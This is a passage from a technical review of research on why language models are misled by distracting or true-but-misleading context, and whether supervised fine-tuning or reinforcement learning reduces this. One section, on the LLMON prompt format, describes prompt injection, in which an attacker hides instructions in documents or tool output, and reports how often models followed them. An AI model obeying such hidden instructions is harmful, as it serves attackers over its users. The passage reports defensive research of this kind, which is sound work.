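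### A true sentence also promotes its own words

True but misleading context might cause errors in a different way. In an example from Kukreja and colleagues, putting "The capital of France is Paris" before the question about Germany raised Berlin's logit by 1.8, presumably because the sentence indicates what sort of answer is expected. By this measure, recall did not weaken. But the sentence also puts "Paris" in the prompt, and *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared there, even a random one, an effect called *contextual entrainment*. A wrong answer can therefore end up with the highest logit even when the context also raises the right answer's logit.

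In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put a true statement about one thing, such as "Paris is part of France", before a question about another, such as which country Tokyo is in. The accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7%. The questions were easy for the model, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

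Entrainment and lost support also seem to involve different parts of the model. None of Llama's twenty intrusion heads is among the 36 heads that *Llama See, Llama Do* linked to entrainment, so an edit aimed at one group may leave the other unchanged.

### Did instruction training create the habit?

*Instruction tuning* turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with good responses. It seems a plausible cause of models following irrelevant information, because a model rewarded for doing what users want might learn to accept whatever they supply.

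*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea some support. The study took questions that models had answered correctly and added a false paragraph backing a wrong answer, presented as either the user's text or the assistant's. All four base models were most easily misled when the paragraph was presented as the assistant's. After instruction tuning, three of the four were most easily misled when the user supplied it in a separate message. Tuning therefore changed which source misled these models most, but this does not show that it made them more gullible overall.

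Direct comparisons mostly support the opposite conclusion. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models a false claim, either in one blunt sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or in a fluent passage about his NBA career. They counted how often each model followed the claim.

| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: tuned | Passage: base | Passage: tuned |
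|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

After tuning, the models were much less likely to accept a bare assertion, but they responded to a well-written falsehood almost as before. Largely the same attention heads governed the choice between context and memory before and after tuning, with different strengths. Training can evidently change how much a model relies on context without creating new mechanisms, which is encouraging for fine-tuning. But a model can rely more on memory in general without being able to tell which context applies.

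True but misleading context, unlike these false statements, need not contradict the model's memory. The true statements that Liu and Chu used are closer to that case, and tuning helped with them too. The base versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral lost 49, 35 and 13 points of accuracy, while tuned Gemma and Llama lost between 6 and 7 points and tuned Mistral lost none. Some of the base models' losses may reflect trouble with the question format. Gemma's base version was less accurate after a true statement about something else (7.6%) than after a false one about the subject of the question (29.3%), which is hard to explain by a tendency to accept what the context states.

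*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models were generally at least as susceptible to contradictory context as tuned ones. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed with the context 18.1% more than its base version did.

The content of the training examples may explain the general pattern. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets had answers that depended on text supplied by the user. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) argues that training a model to answer from the question alone encourages it to rely on stored knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on answers it already knew made it rely more on memory and less on context.

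Base models already have a strong tendency to follow information that does not answer the question, so instruction tuning probably did not create it. Tuning often weakens it. Models may well learn the tendency from ordinary text, where earlier sentences usually help to predict later ones. Comparing base models with tuned ones cannot test that explanation, because both had the same initial training.

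### Matching the repair to the cause

If the model doesn't know the answer, it needs the missing fact, whether from training, an edit to its weights or a better document in the prompt. If it knows the answer but the distractor disrupts its recall, the remedy would be to change the components that weaken the right answer or promote the distractor's words. That change would not help a model that never knew the answer. If the model has a habit of using whatever is in the prompt, it would need training examples in which similar sentences sometimes answer the question and sometimes do not, so that it has to judge relevance.

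Models sometimes follow information even when they can recognise that it does not apply to the question. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked models separately whether each true distractor applied to the question. The models recognised only 62.4% of the mismatches, although every distractor stated its date, place or entity. Even where they recognised the mismatch, they chose the misleading answer to the question 20.3% of the time. If those 200 questions resemble the full set, roughly two fifths of the errors occurred where the model could recognise the mismatch. Training a model to label context as relevant or irrelevant may not fix these errors unless it also learns to act on the label.

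The experiments with unrelated text distinguish disturbed recall from ignorance, because that text offers no clue to follow. When the context is true but misleading, the causes of error are still hard to separate. A model that recognises the mismatch and still answers wrongly may have held the right answer too weakly, lost support for it, or given too much weight to words it had just seen. One way to test this would be to mask the intrusion heads and the entrainment heads separately on the *MisleadQA* questions that a model answers correctly with high confidence. If neither mask reduced the errors, there would be little reason to edit those heads.

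## Does supervised fine-tuning teach a model to ignore distracting information?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore distractors if the training examples contain them. Training only on the subject matter of the questions helps much less. The gains from training on distractors are best established for distractors that resemble those in the training set. No published study appears to have trained a model on *TruthTrap* or on distractors verified as true.

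### Medical training does not protect against stray medical remarks

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedDistractQA, a benchmark built from multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write a sentence that used a medical term from a wrong option but had no bearing on the case.

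The benchmark has two versions. In the "nonliteral" version, the term loses its medical meaning, as when a patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. In the "bystander" version, somebody else has the condition. One question describes a man with slurred speech who smells of alcohol, with an added sentence about a friend of his aunt who carries candy because she gets low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

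The patients are fictional, so these sentences are "true" only in that the case presents them as facts. The bystander sentences still come close to true but misleading context. Like the sentence about Nebraska's wage in 1998, they give correct information about the wrong thing, here the wrong person. They should be easier to dismiss than a *TruthTrap* hint, though, and the researchers call the added statements "comically irrelevant".

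The distractors lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the version. General open models lost 10.9% in the nonliteral version and 10.6% in the bystander version. Open models with medical fine-tuning lost 10.0% in the nonliteral version and 9.0% in the bystander version. Proprietary models lost less than 4% in both.

Vishwanath and colleagues tested whether several kinds of training changed these losses. Each p-value below is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

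| Training | Effect on resistance to distractors | p, nonliteral | p, bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tuning, all models | No significant difference | 0.683 | 0.550 |
| Meerkat, compared with its base model | Better | 0.0438 | 0.00218 |
| UltraMedical, compared with the same base model | Worse, but not significantly | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Distilled reasoning training | Worse | 0.0585 | 0.00262 |

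The first comparison mixes models of different sizes and designs, which could hide a modest effect. Meerkat and UltraMedical are easier to compare because both are medical models that started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their results were opposite, so the subject of the training cannot explain the difference. Something else about Meerkat's training must have helped, but the experiment does not show what it was.

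*Distilled reasoning training* teaches a model to imitate reasoning that another, usually stronger, model wrote. It lowered accuracy on the ordinary questions and made the models easier to distract, although the increase in distractibility was statistically significant only in the bystander version. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference (p = 0.341).

Models that scored higher without distractors generally saw their scores fall less when distractors were added, as one would expect if well-learned answers are harder to disrupt. But although both medical Llama models scored higher than their base model on questions without distractors, only one resisted distractors better. Medical training can evidently raise a model's score without making it more resistant to distractors.

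### How to turn one question into training examples

Training a model to ignore distractors requires examples that contain them, and a trainer could make one from the *TruthTrap* question about Jamalzadeh's first wife. The example would combine the question's explanation, about his Swiss first wife Josephine, with its hint, about his German second wife, as follows.

| Context in the prompt | Question | Answer to learn | Habit it discourages |
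|---|---|---|---|
| None | First wife's country? | Switzerland | Answering only when context is present |
| Explanation | First wife's country? | Switzerland | Ignoring all context |
| Hint | First wife's country? | Switzerland | Following all context |
| Both, in random order | First wife's country? | Switzerland | Following whichever sentence comes last |
| Hint | Second wife's country? | Germany | Rejecting any sentence about the second marriage |

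*TruthTrap* supplies the material for the first four rows, but the trainer would have to write the question in the fifth. That row may be the most valuable. The answer in the other rows is always Switzerland, so a model could get them all right by memorising one word. The fifth row changes only the question from the third, which makes the third row's distractor the answer. The model therefore can't rely on the sentence's style or truth to decide whether to use it.

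If the model has never learned about Josephine, training on the third row teaches it either to memorise the fact or to guess. The trainer should therefore first ask the model each question without context, as Wang and colleagues did for *MisleadQA*. If the model does not know the answer, the training example should pair the hint with "insufficient information" instead.

Many examples would need that label. The models in *TruthTrap* answered about 48% of the English questions correctly without context, but a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of its guesses right. If $k$ is the share of answers that a model knows, then

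$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.48, \qquad \text{so} \quad k \approx 0.31$$

On this rough estimate, about seven in ten hints should lead to an abstention. The trainer cannot tell which ones from a single correct answer, so they should ask each question several times, with the options in a different order each time.

A model that already knows about Josephine can answer "Switzerland" without reading the explanation, so the example does little to teach it to use context. Explanations teach this best on questions the model cannot answer without them.

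Once the examples are ready, the trainer runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The test questions should come from Wikipedia pages not used in training, because *TruthTrap* has several questions per page and a fact learned from one might answer another. Some should also use a kind of distractor absent from the training examples. For example, a model trained on sentences about the wrong person could be tested on sentences about the wrong year. Otherwise, a high score might show only that the model has learned to spot one kind of misleading sentence.

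### Early training on search results

Researchers first trained models on distractors to improve retrieval-augmented generation, where useless search results are common. According to Amiraz and colleagues, the usual method is to fine-tune a model on questions accompanied by both relevant and irrelevant passages. Some teams used whatever passages a standard search returned. RetRobust, a method Yoran and colleagues published in 2024, added examples with deliberately irrelevant passages, drawn at random from the top search results.

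Two other methods from 2024, RAFT and RAAT, also trained models on a mix of useful and useless documents, and RAAT added false ones. These methods established the basic approach, but their results are hard to apply to true but misleading context, because ordinary search results include both passages that name a rival answer and passages that are just useless.

### Choosing the passages that distract most

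Amiraz and colleagues wanted training passages that were more likely to mislead, so they chose them by their distracting-effect score, the probability that a model fails to abstain. For a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, the score is

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

The model abstains by replying "NO-RESPONSE." If it gives this reply a probability of 0.05, the passage scores 0.95. Calculating the score takes little compute because the model processes the prompt without generating an answer.

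The researchers called passages that scored above 0.8 "hard" and those below 0.2 "weak". When the prompt also contained a passage with the right answer, adding a hard distractor lowered the accuracy of seven models by about 6 to 11 points, and adding a weak one lowered it by about 0.5 to 5 points. But the score depends partly on how well a model follows instructions. Falcon-3-3B often answered no matter what the passage contained, so almost every passage scored as distracting for that model.

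Many of the passages with the highest scores were probably true. An ordinary search of Wikipedia produced the most hard distractors when a second model reordered the results to put the most relevant-looking ones first. For example, one question asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005, but a retrieved passage says that episodes with a new English dub aired there from September 29, 2007. That passage received the maximum score from all seven models, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even with the right passage in the prompt.

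Claude wrote additional distractors of four kinds: passages meant to be factually correct, and passages that described a hypothetical situation, denied a wrong answer or presented one as uncertain. The supposedly correct passages were the least distracting. The researchers removed passages that contained or implied the right answer, but they describe no check that the "factually correct" ones were true. The *One Piece* passage suggests that true passages can be highly distracting, so Claude's may have been weak for a reason other than being true.

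Amiraz and colleagues took 800 training questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and gave each one five passages. In one training set, the passages were the top five search results. In the "hard" set, half of the examples combined one relevant passage with the four most distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting passages and no relevant one. In both sets, the model learned to give the right answer even when no passage contained it. The researchers trained two Llama models with low-rank adapters and tested them on new questions from Natural Questions and three other collections.

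The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B on three of the four collections.

| Questions | Passages in the test | Before training | Trained on search results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search results | 48.2 | 54.9 | 51.8 |
| Natural Questions | Hard distractors | 31.0 | 39.1 | 47.6 |
| PopQA | Search results | 45.9 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
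| PopQA | Hard distractors | 30.5 | 42.3 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA | Search results | 84.2 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| TriviaQA | Hard distractors | 61.3 | 71.5 | 79.2 |

Training on hard distractors worked best when the researchers chose the test passages the same way. When the test passages were ordinary search results, the model did slightly better after training on ordinary search results. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B was a partial exception, because on TriviaQA it scored best after training on hard distractors with both kinds of test passage.

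The training also seems to carry over to other data. The model trained on ordinary search results gained 8 to 12 points on hard distractors, and training on either set helped with questions from collections not used in training. If training only taught models to recognise particular passages, neither gain should have appeared.

It is less certain that the models learned to resist being misled. The largest gains came on prompts where no passage contained the answer. On those from Natural Questions, hard training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12.8% to 32.0%. The prompt asked for an answer based on the passages, so the untrained model may sometimes have declined to answer, which counts as an error. Training it to fall back on memory would raise its score even if distractors had never misled it. Separate figures for misled answers and abstentions would show whether the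 model was misled less often or just declined less often.

### Sentences written to favour a wrong answer

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote the distractors in *Breaking Focus* to fit particular wrong options, much as the *TruthTrap* annotators did. One question asks how drinking coffee affects your growth, and the right answer is that it doesn't. The distractor says that, according to some studies, too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, then answered that coffee prevents you from growing taller.

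A computer search found these sentences. For each wrong option, one model wrote a sentence that hinted at it without contradicting the right answer. A target model then answered the altered question five times. If it failed every time, the researchers kept the question. Otherwise the search could add more sentences, starting with the version that had the highest value:

$$V = \frac{e^{\,2/r}}{d}$$

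Here $r$ is the share of the five answers that were correct, and $d$ is the number of rounds of added sentences. After one round, a question the model answers correctly once in five tries has a value of about 22,000, while one it answers correctly four times has a value of about 12. The search therefore follows the most damaging versions almost exclusively.

This makes the test severe. GPT-4o's accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 95.0% to 37.5%. Like *TruthTrap*, the test does not measure how often ordinary text misleads a model.

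The distractors resemble true but misleading context, though Huang and colleagues do not report checking whether they were true. Five students reviewed 800 altered questions and judged that the distractors had left the right answer unchanged in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the source of the questions. Some answers counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable, because the distractor had changed the right answer.

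The researchers assembled about 1,200 pairs of right and wrong answers and used direct preference optimization, which is preference training rather than supervised fine-tuning in the strict sense. They held out a fifth of the pairs for testing and kept all versions of each original question on the same side of the split.

| Model | Correct on altered questions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
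| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o, without this training, scored 56.8% on the same test. The gains are far too large to be due to chance, even with only about 240 test questions. By contrast, telling seven models to ignore irrelevant details changed each model's accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction.

Huang and colleagues argue that the models learned to ignore distractors rather than learning new facts, because 76% to 82% of the answers that were "originally" wrong stayed wrong after training. "Originally" must refer to the questions without added sentences. Phi-3.5-mini got 80.5% of the altered questions wrong, and if 82.1% of those answers had stayed wrong, its accuracy on those questions could not have risen above 34%, but it did. On that reading, the figure supports their argument, since the model corrected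 many more of the answers it got wrong because of distractors than of those it got wrong without them.

But the models may have learned a shortcut. The added sentences always favoured a wrong option in both training and testing, so a model could improve by rejecting whichever option the extra text seemed to support. The fifth row of the Jamalzadeh table would penalise this shortcut, but this experiment had no equivalent.

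One published answer also casts doubt on whether the models had learned to judge relevance. When asked where it never stops raining, the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote that "there is no place that has rain literally all the time" was not one of the options, then correctly chose that option. One example is weak evidence. A test that mixed helpful additions with misleading ones could show whether the model was comparing the added text with the question.

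### Judging each passage before answering

A model might resist distractors better if it had to assess each passage before answering. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested RW-Steering, a method that trains models to do this. The distractors were fake news, false statements, hate speech and private data, mixed with relevant passages. Unlike true but misleading context, these are objectionable whatever the question.

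The name comes from the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn to associate one thing with another. Wang, Liu and colleagues use it to predict how much influence another passage of a given type will gain. If $V_i$ is the share of the model's output that already reflects passages of type $i$, the increase is

$$\Delta V_i = c\,(1 - V_i)$$

where $c$ is roughly constant for a fixed amount of context. With $c = 0.5$, the first bad passage raises the share from 0 to 0.5, and the second raises it only to 0.75. The formula is an analogy and does not describe the model's workings, but the pattern it predicts did appear. In a prompt with twenty passages, replacing one good passage with a bad one cut the answer quality of a small Qwen2 model from 74.1 to 61.9 on a 100-point scale. Replacing eighteen more cut it by only another 14 points.

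RW-Steering uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a longer target text, in which the model labels each passage as appropriate or inappropriate, explains which passages to trust, and then answers. The training set also includes extra examples with no more than three inappropriate passages, because the model will sometimes miss one when labeling, and even one can do considerable damage.

| Answer quality of Qwen2, by share of bad passages | 0% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
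|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| Model labels passages, software removes the bad ones | 74.9 | 72.7 | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| RW-Steering | 77.6 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.2 |

Simpler fine-tuning, in which the model learned only to give good answers, worked about as well when the share of bad passages was the same in training and testing. When the share changed, performance dropped sharply, sometimes below that of the model without fine-tuning. Training on several shares helped, but the model still did not perform well across the full range. Training with one hint added to each *TruthTrap* question might therefore produce a model that fails when a search returns ten misleading passages or none.

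When the researchers trained models first to label passages and then, as a separate exercise, to answer questions, the models got better at detecting bad passages, but their answers were no better than after simple fine-tuning. Models tested on *MisleadQA* had also recognised mismatches without always acting on them. Training appears to work better when the model has to judge the passages and use that judgment in the same response.

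The size of RW-Steering's gain is uncertain because GPT-4o graded the answers. Quality was the average of two grades, one for agreement with a reference answer and one for keeping bad material out. Human graders checked 100 samples from Gemma-2-2B, and the paper reports that they agreed closely with GPT-4o, but the two differed on the size of the improvement in the second grade. With RW-Steering, that grade rose from 55.3 to 85.5 when GPT-4o did the grading and from 70.0 to 80.0 when humans did, a gain about a third as large.

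The tests varied the share of bad passages but not their kinds, so they don't show whether the method would work on unfamiliar distractors. To use it on true but misleading context, a trainer would also need labels that record whether a passage applies to the question. The sentence about Nebraska's wage in 1998, for example, would not count as inappropriate under any of the four standards used here.

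### Telling the model which text to use

Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, instead had the prompt itself state which instruction the model should carry out and which data it should use. The LLMON format, developed at IBM, puts every instruction and every piece of data in a separate block with its own identifier, and another block specifies which of them to use.

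To teach models to obey that block, the researchers made 133,000 variants of 67,000 ordinary training examples. They added up to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data from other examples, but left the right answer unchanged. For instance, a prompt may contain instructions to summarise, translate and count words, and the model must carry out only the one named in the block. A model that follows the most recent or most forceful instruction will often produce the wrong output and receive a higher loss.

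The researchers trained two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and preference training. Ordinary examples made up nearly 94% of the fine-tuning text, to keep the models from losing their general abilities. The tests measured *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document or a software tool's output. Conventionally trained versions of the models followed the hidden instruction in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, while the LLMON versions followed it in at most 5.6%.

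Shbita and colleagues also used a separate set of attacks to compare familiar and unfamiliar kinds of hidden instruction. The smaller model resisted 90.3% of the familiar kinds and 79.0% of the unfamiliar ones, and the larger model resisted 83.6% and 75.9%. Most of the protection carried over to the unfamiliar kinds. None of the other experiments shows this much carryover to a new kind of distractor.

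The distractor variants may have contributed little to the improvement. They made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning text, and the training also included 130,000 examples of prompt injection. The main results do not separate the effects of these two kinds of data.

None of these tests involved a misleading fact, and the format would do little to help with one. The block that names the data would have to leave out the sentence about Nebraska's wage in 1998, and software that could identify that sentence could have kept it out of the prompt in the first place.

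## Does reinforcement learning work better than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) probably works better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment, and its gains are less certain than they appear from the headline figures. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained three models with both methods on the same collection of distractors. In tests with distractors in the prompt, RL raised the average score in 17 of 18 comparisons, while SFT lowered it in eight of nine.

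### Eleven datasets and three kinds of distractor

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, NoisyBench, by adding distractors to eleven existing datasets.

| Task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | SealQA, MultihopRAG, Musique |
| Reasoning about logic, mathematics and science | BBEH-Mini, AIME25, GPQA-Diamond |
| Avoiding social bias and signs of harmful goals | BBQ, Self-Awareness, Survival-Instinct |
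| Using software tools to serve customers | TauBench Retail, TauBench Airline |

Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four versions: with no distractor, after 100 unrelated documents, after 20 unrelated chat histories, and after a "hard" distractor, which resembles the question but should not help answer it. Most distractors exceed 12,000 tokens, whereas *TruthTrap* adds a single sentence.

The hard distractors for the document questions came with the original datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others, under instructions to produce plausible, on-topic text that would leave the right answer unchanged. Nobody verified that this text was true. In one of the automatic filters, a model was instructed to ensure that each distractor was "factually false", although the detailed criteria mostly required the text to be irrelevant. The results therefore apply only indirectly to true but misleading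 context.

One of the borrowed distractors does come close. The question is who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often, and the added text includes a comment that Taylor Swift now has the most wins, with four, which is true of performers. But the sound engineer Serban Ghenea is listed in the same text with five, so this distractor seems to contain the right answer as well.

### Rewarding the answer or the evidence

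For training, Lee and colleagues built a separate collection, NoisyInstruct, from an Nvidia dataset that covers mathematics, coding, science, conversation, safety and several languages. They combined each question with a distractor, a helpful passage, both or neither. The helpful passage, which they call a "hint", gives background that leads towards the answer without stating it. The hints in *TruthTrap*, by contrast, are the misleading sentences.

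In the SFT version, the model learned to reproduce both the answer and the helpful information. The RL versions used GRPO, the method that Su and colleagues had applied to stray instructions. The model writes three answers to each prompt, and each answer $i$ gets this score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If all three answers earn the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal.

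The simpler reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. Lee and colleagues then added a *rationale-aware reward* (RARE), which the model earns by copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked section of its response. A second model compares that section with the reference text and gives it 1 or 0. Lee and colleagues define the reward in words and do not state how they weight its parts. With equal weights, it would be

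$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{reference}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains both sentences about Jamalzadeh's marriages and asks about his first wife. If all three answers are "Germany", the simpler reward gives them the same score. With RARE, an answer that quoted the sentence about Josephine would score higher than the other two, so training would favour finding the right evidence even before the model used it properly. If the question were about his second wife, RARE would reward quoting the other sentence. The reward depends on how well the quoted context matches the question, so it trains something close to the skill that *TruthTrap* calls for.

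It helps less when the prompt contains only the misleading sentence, as in the main *TruthTrap* test, because there is no useful sentence to quote. A trainer would have to reward something else, such as pointing out that the misleading sentence is about the wrong marriage.

RL also depends on what the model can already do. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Leaving the other rewards aside, the chance that a group of three contains both right and wrong answers is

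$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

This is 75% when $p$ is 0.5 but 3% when $p$ is 0.01. RL can therefore strengthen an answer that distractors sometimes displace, but it teaches little about facts the model almost never gets right. SFT doesn't have this limit because the trainer supplies the answer.

### The scores with hard distractors

The table gives the average score over the eleven datasets when the prompt contained a hard distractor. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean. The ordinary means are calculated from their results for each dataset. "Prompt" is the untrained model given special instructions for working with long documents.

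| Model | Average | Untrained | Prompt | SFT | RL, answer only | RL with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Harmonic | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| | Ordinary | 34.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Harmonic | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| | Ordinary | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harmonic | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
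| | Ordinary | 50.3 | 50.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

RL scored higher than SFT on both averages in all three models. In the two smaller models, answer-only RL produced most of the improvement, although the abstract describes it as a failure, and RARE added about 2 points to that. In the largest model, answer-only RL did no better than the prompt, and even RARE scored less than 3 points above the untrained model.

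Lee and colleagues' scores are more lenient than the accuracy figures in *TruthTrap*. For most datasets, a model passes a question if at least one of eight attempts is right. The original benchmark didn't specify a number of attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 25% chance of answering each question correctly would still pass 90% of them. The customer service tasks instead require every attempt to succeed.

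### One low score can dominate the average

The harmonic mean of $n$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

Very low scores dominate the sum in the denominator. The untrained DeepSeek model scored 0.8 on TauBench Retail with hard distractors, and that score contributes 1.25 to a sum of 1.74, while the other ten scores together contribute 0.49.

This explains the study's most striking number, that model's 80.6% drop when hard distractors were added. With an ordinary mean, the drop is about 45%. The abstract attributes a fall of "up to 80%" to state-of-the-art models, but the figure comes from a small model with 8 billion weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the seven models Lee and colleagues tested, lost 38%, or 29% with an ordinary mean. The listing of *Lost in the Noise* at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has a slightly different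 title but repeats the 80% claim.

The harmonic mean also exaggerates the one case in which SFT appeared to help. SFT raised the DeepSeek model's average from 6.3 to 14.7 because its TauBench Retail score rose from 0.8 to 3.9. The average would have reached 14.7 even if the other ten scores had not changed.

The ordinary mean also rose, from 26.8 to 34.7, mostly because the model gained 35 points each on the Self-Awareness and Survival-Instinct tests. But the prompt alone had raised those scores by 32 and 40 points, so the model did not need SFT to improve on them. On MultihopRAG, where the model must find its answer in documents, SFT lowered the score from 26.0 to 17.0.

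### A misprint and two different baselines

The largest reported gain for RARE is almost certainly a misprint. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Qwen3-4B's average with random documents rises from 35.7 to 55.5, an increase of 55.4%. But the eleven scores in the table row with the 55.5 average have a harmonic mean of 44.6, which makes the increase about 25%. Their ordinary mean is 51.0, so using that instead would not give 55.5 either.

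A second, more important inconsistency is in the scores Lee and colleagues report for the untrained Qwen3-4B. The scores reported with the benchmark results differ widely from those reported with the training results, although they describe both as the same model.

| Qwen3-4B, harmonic mean | Untrained, benchmark results | Untrained, training results | After RL with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 45.2 | 35.7 | 44.6 (corrected) |
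| Random chat histories | 46.5 | 34.8 | 40.8 |
| Hard distractors | 32.7 | 24.6 | 33.4 |

Measured against the higher baseline, RARE raised the score by 0.7 points with hard distractors and lowered it with the other two kinds. The gap between the two baselines comes largely from mathematics and science. With hard distractors, the untrained model scored 59.3 on AIME25 in the benchmark results but 14.4 in the training results. A tighter limit on reasoning length or an earlier release of the model could have caused the difference, but Lee and colleagues give no reason.

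If the same limit or release was used before and after training, the comparison between methods is still fair, but the trained model may be no better than the standard one. The DeepSeek model's gains are the most trustworthy because its untrained scores are identical in both places.

### How much RL helped with misleading documents

The three document datasets are the closest to *TruthTrap* because their misleading passages can suggest a wrong factual answer. With hard distractors, the two sets of baseline scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B on these datasets differ by less than 2 points, so the discrepancy hardly affects the results below.

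| Model and dataset | No distractor, untrained | Hard distractor, untrained | SFT | RL, answer only | RL with RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, SealQA | 36.0 | 21.1 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek, MultihopRAG | 73.0 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek, Musique | 60.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, SealQA | 52.8 | 33.1 | 13.1 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MultihopRAG | 75.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 32.0 |
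| Qwen3-4B, Musique | 70.0 | 17.5 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |

In the DeepSeek model, answer-only RL recovered 45% of the loss on MultihopRAG and half of the loss on Musique. The model did slightly better without the extra reward for quoting evidence than with it. In Qwen3-4B, RARE recovered only 3 of the roughly 50 points lost on each dataset. Most of that model's overall gain came from other kinds of tasks.

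Higher scores also do not necessarily mean greater robustness to distractors. Lee and colleagues found that training with RARE improved scores on prompts without distractors too. The training set contains a lot of mathematics and science, so the models may have become better at those subjects in general. Running RL on the same questions with every distractor removed would separate the two effects.

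### Why SFT failed here

Lee and colleagues attribute SFT's poor results to *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities through later training. The scores are consistent with this explanation. For example, SFT cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's AIME25 score with hard distractors from 55.3 to 30.6, while a model that had merely failed to learn to ignore distractors would have stayed near its old score.

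Amiraz and colleagues found that SFT improved performance, but they trained and tested only on factual questions with retrieved passages. NoisyInstruct mixes many subjects and formats, and the tests include competition mathematics and flight booking. Training can improve a model on one task while making it worse at many others, which a test of that one task would not reveal.

The range of tests cannot be the whole explanation, because SFT also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on document questions, from 60.4 to 28.7 on Musique with random documents in the prompt. The training data may matter more. Amiraz and colleagues trained on questions much like their test questions, whereas Lee and colleagues added distractors to a general collection and hoped the skill would carry over.

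Lee and colleagues also trained a different kind of model, the *reasoning model*, which writes out its thinking before it answers. SFT makes such a model imitate text it did not write, which can disrupt habits from earlier training. RL trains the model on its own reasoning and penalises drift from the starting model. Vishwanath and colleagues had also found that training on another model's reasoning made medical models easier to distract.

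The SFT settings may have contributed to the damage. The learning rate, which scales the size of each change to the weights, was ten times higher for SFT than for RL. Amiraz and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, a more limited change. Lee and colleagues report only one set of SFT settings, so gentler settings might have done less damage. Their results are good evidence against SFT on a broad mixture with these settings, but weak evidence against SFT on a small, carefully matched set of examples like the one sketched for Jamalzadeh.

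One published response from an SFT-trained model suggests that distraction was not the only problem. The question describes a Polish student and a Thai student and asks whose parents were too controlling. The right answer is that the text does not say. The model correctly judged that the added documents were probably irrelevant, but then claimed, without any basis in the question, that the Thai student was in trouble with their parents.

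### More reasoning, lower accuracy

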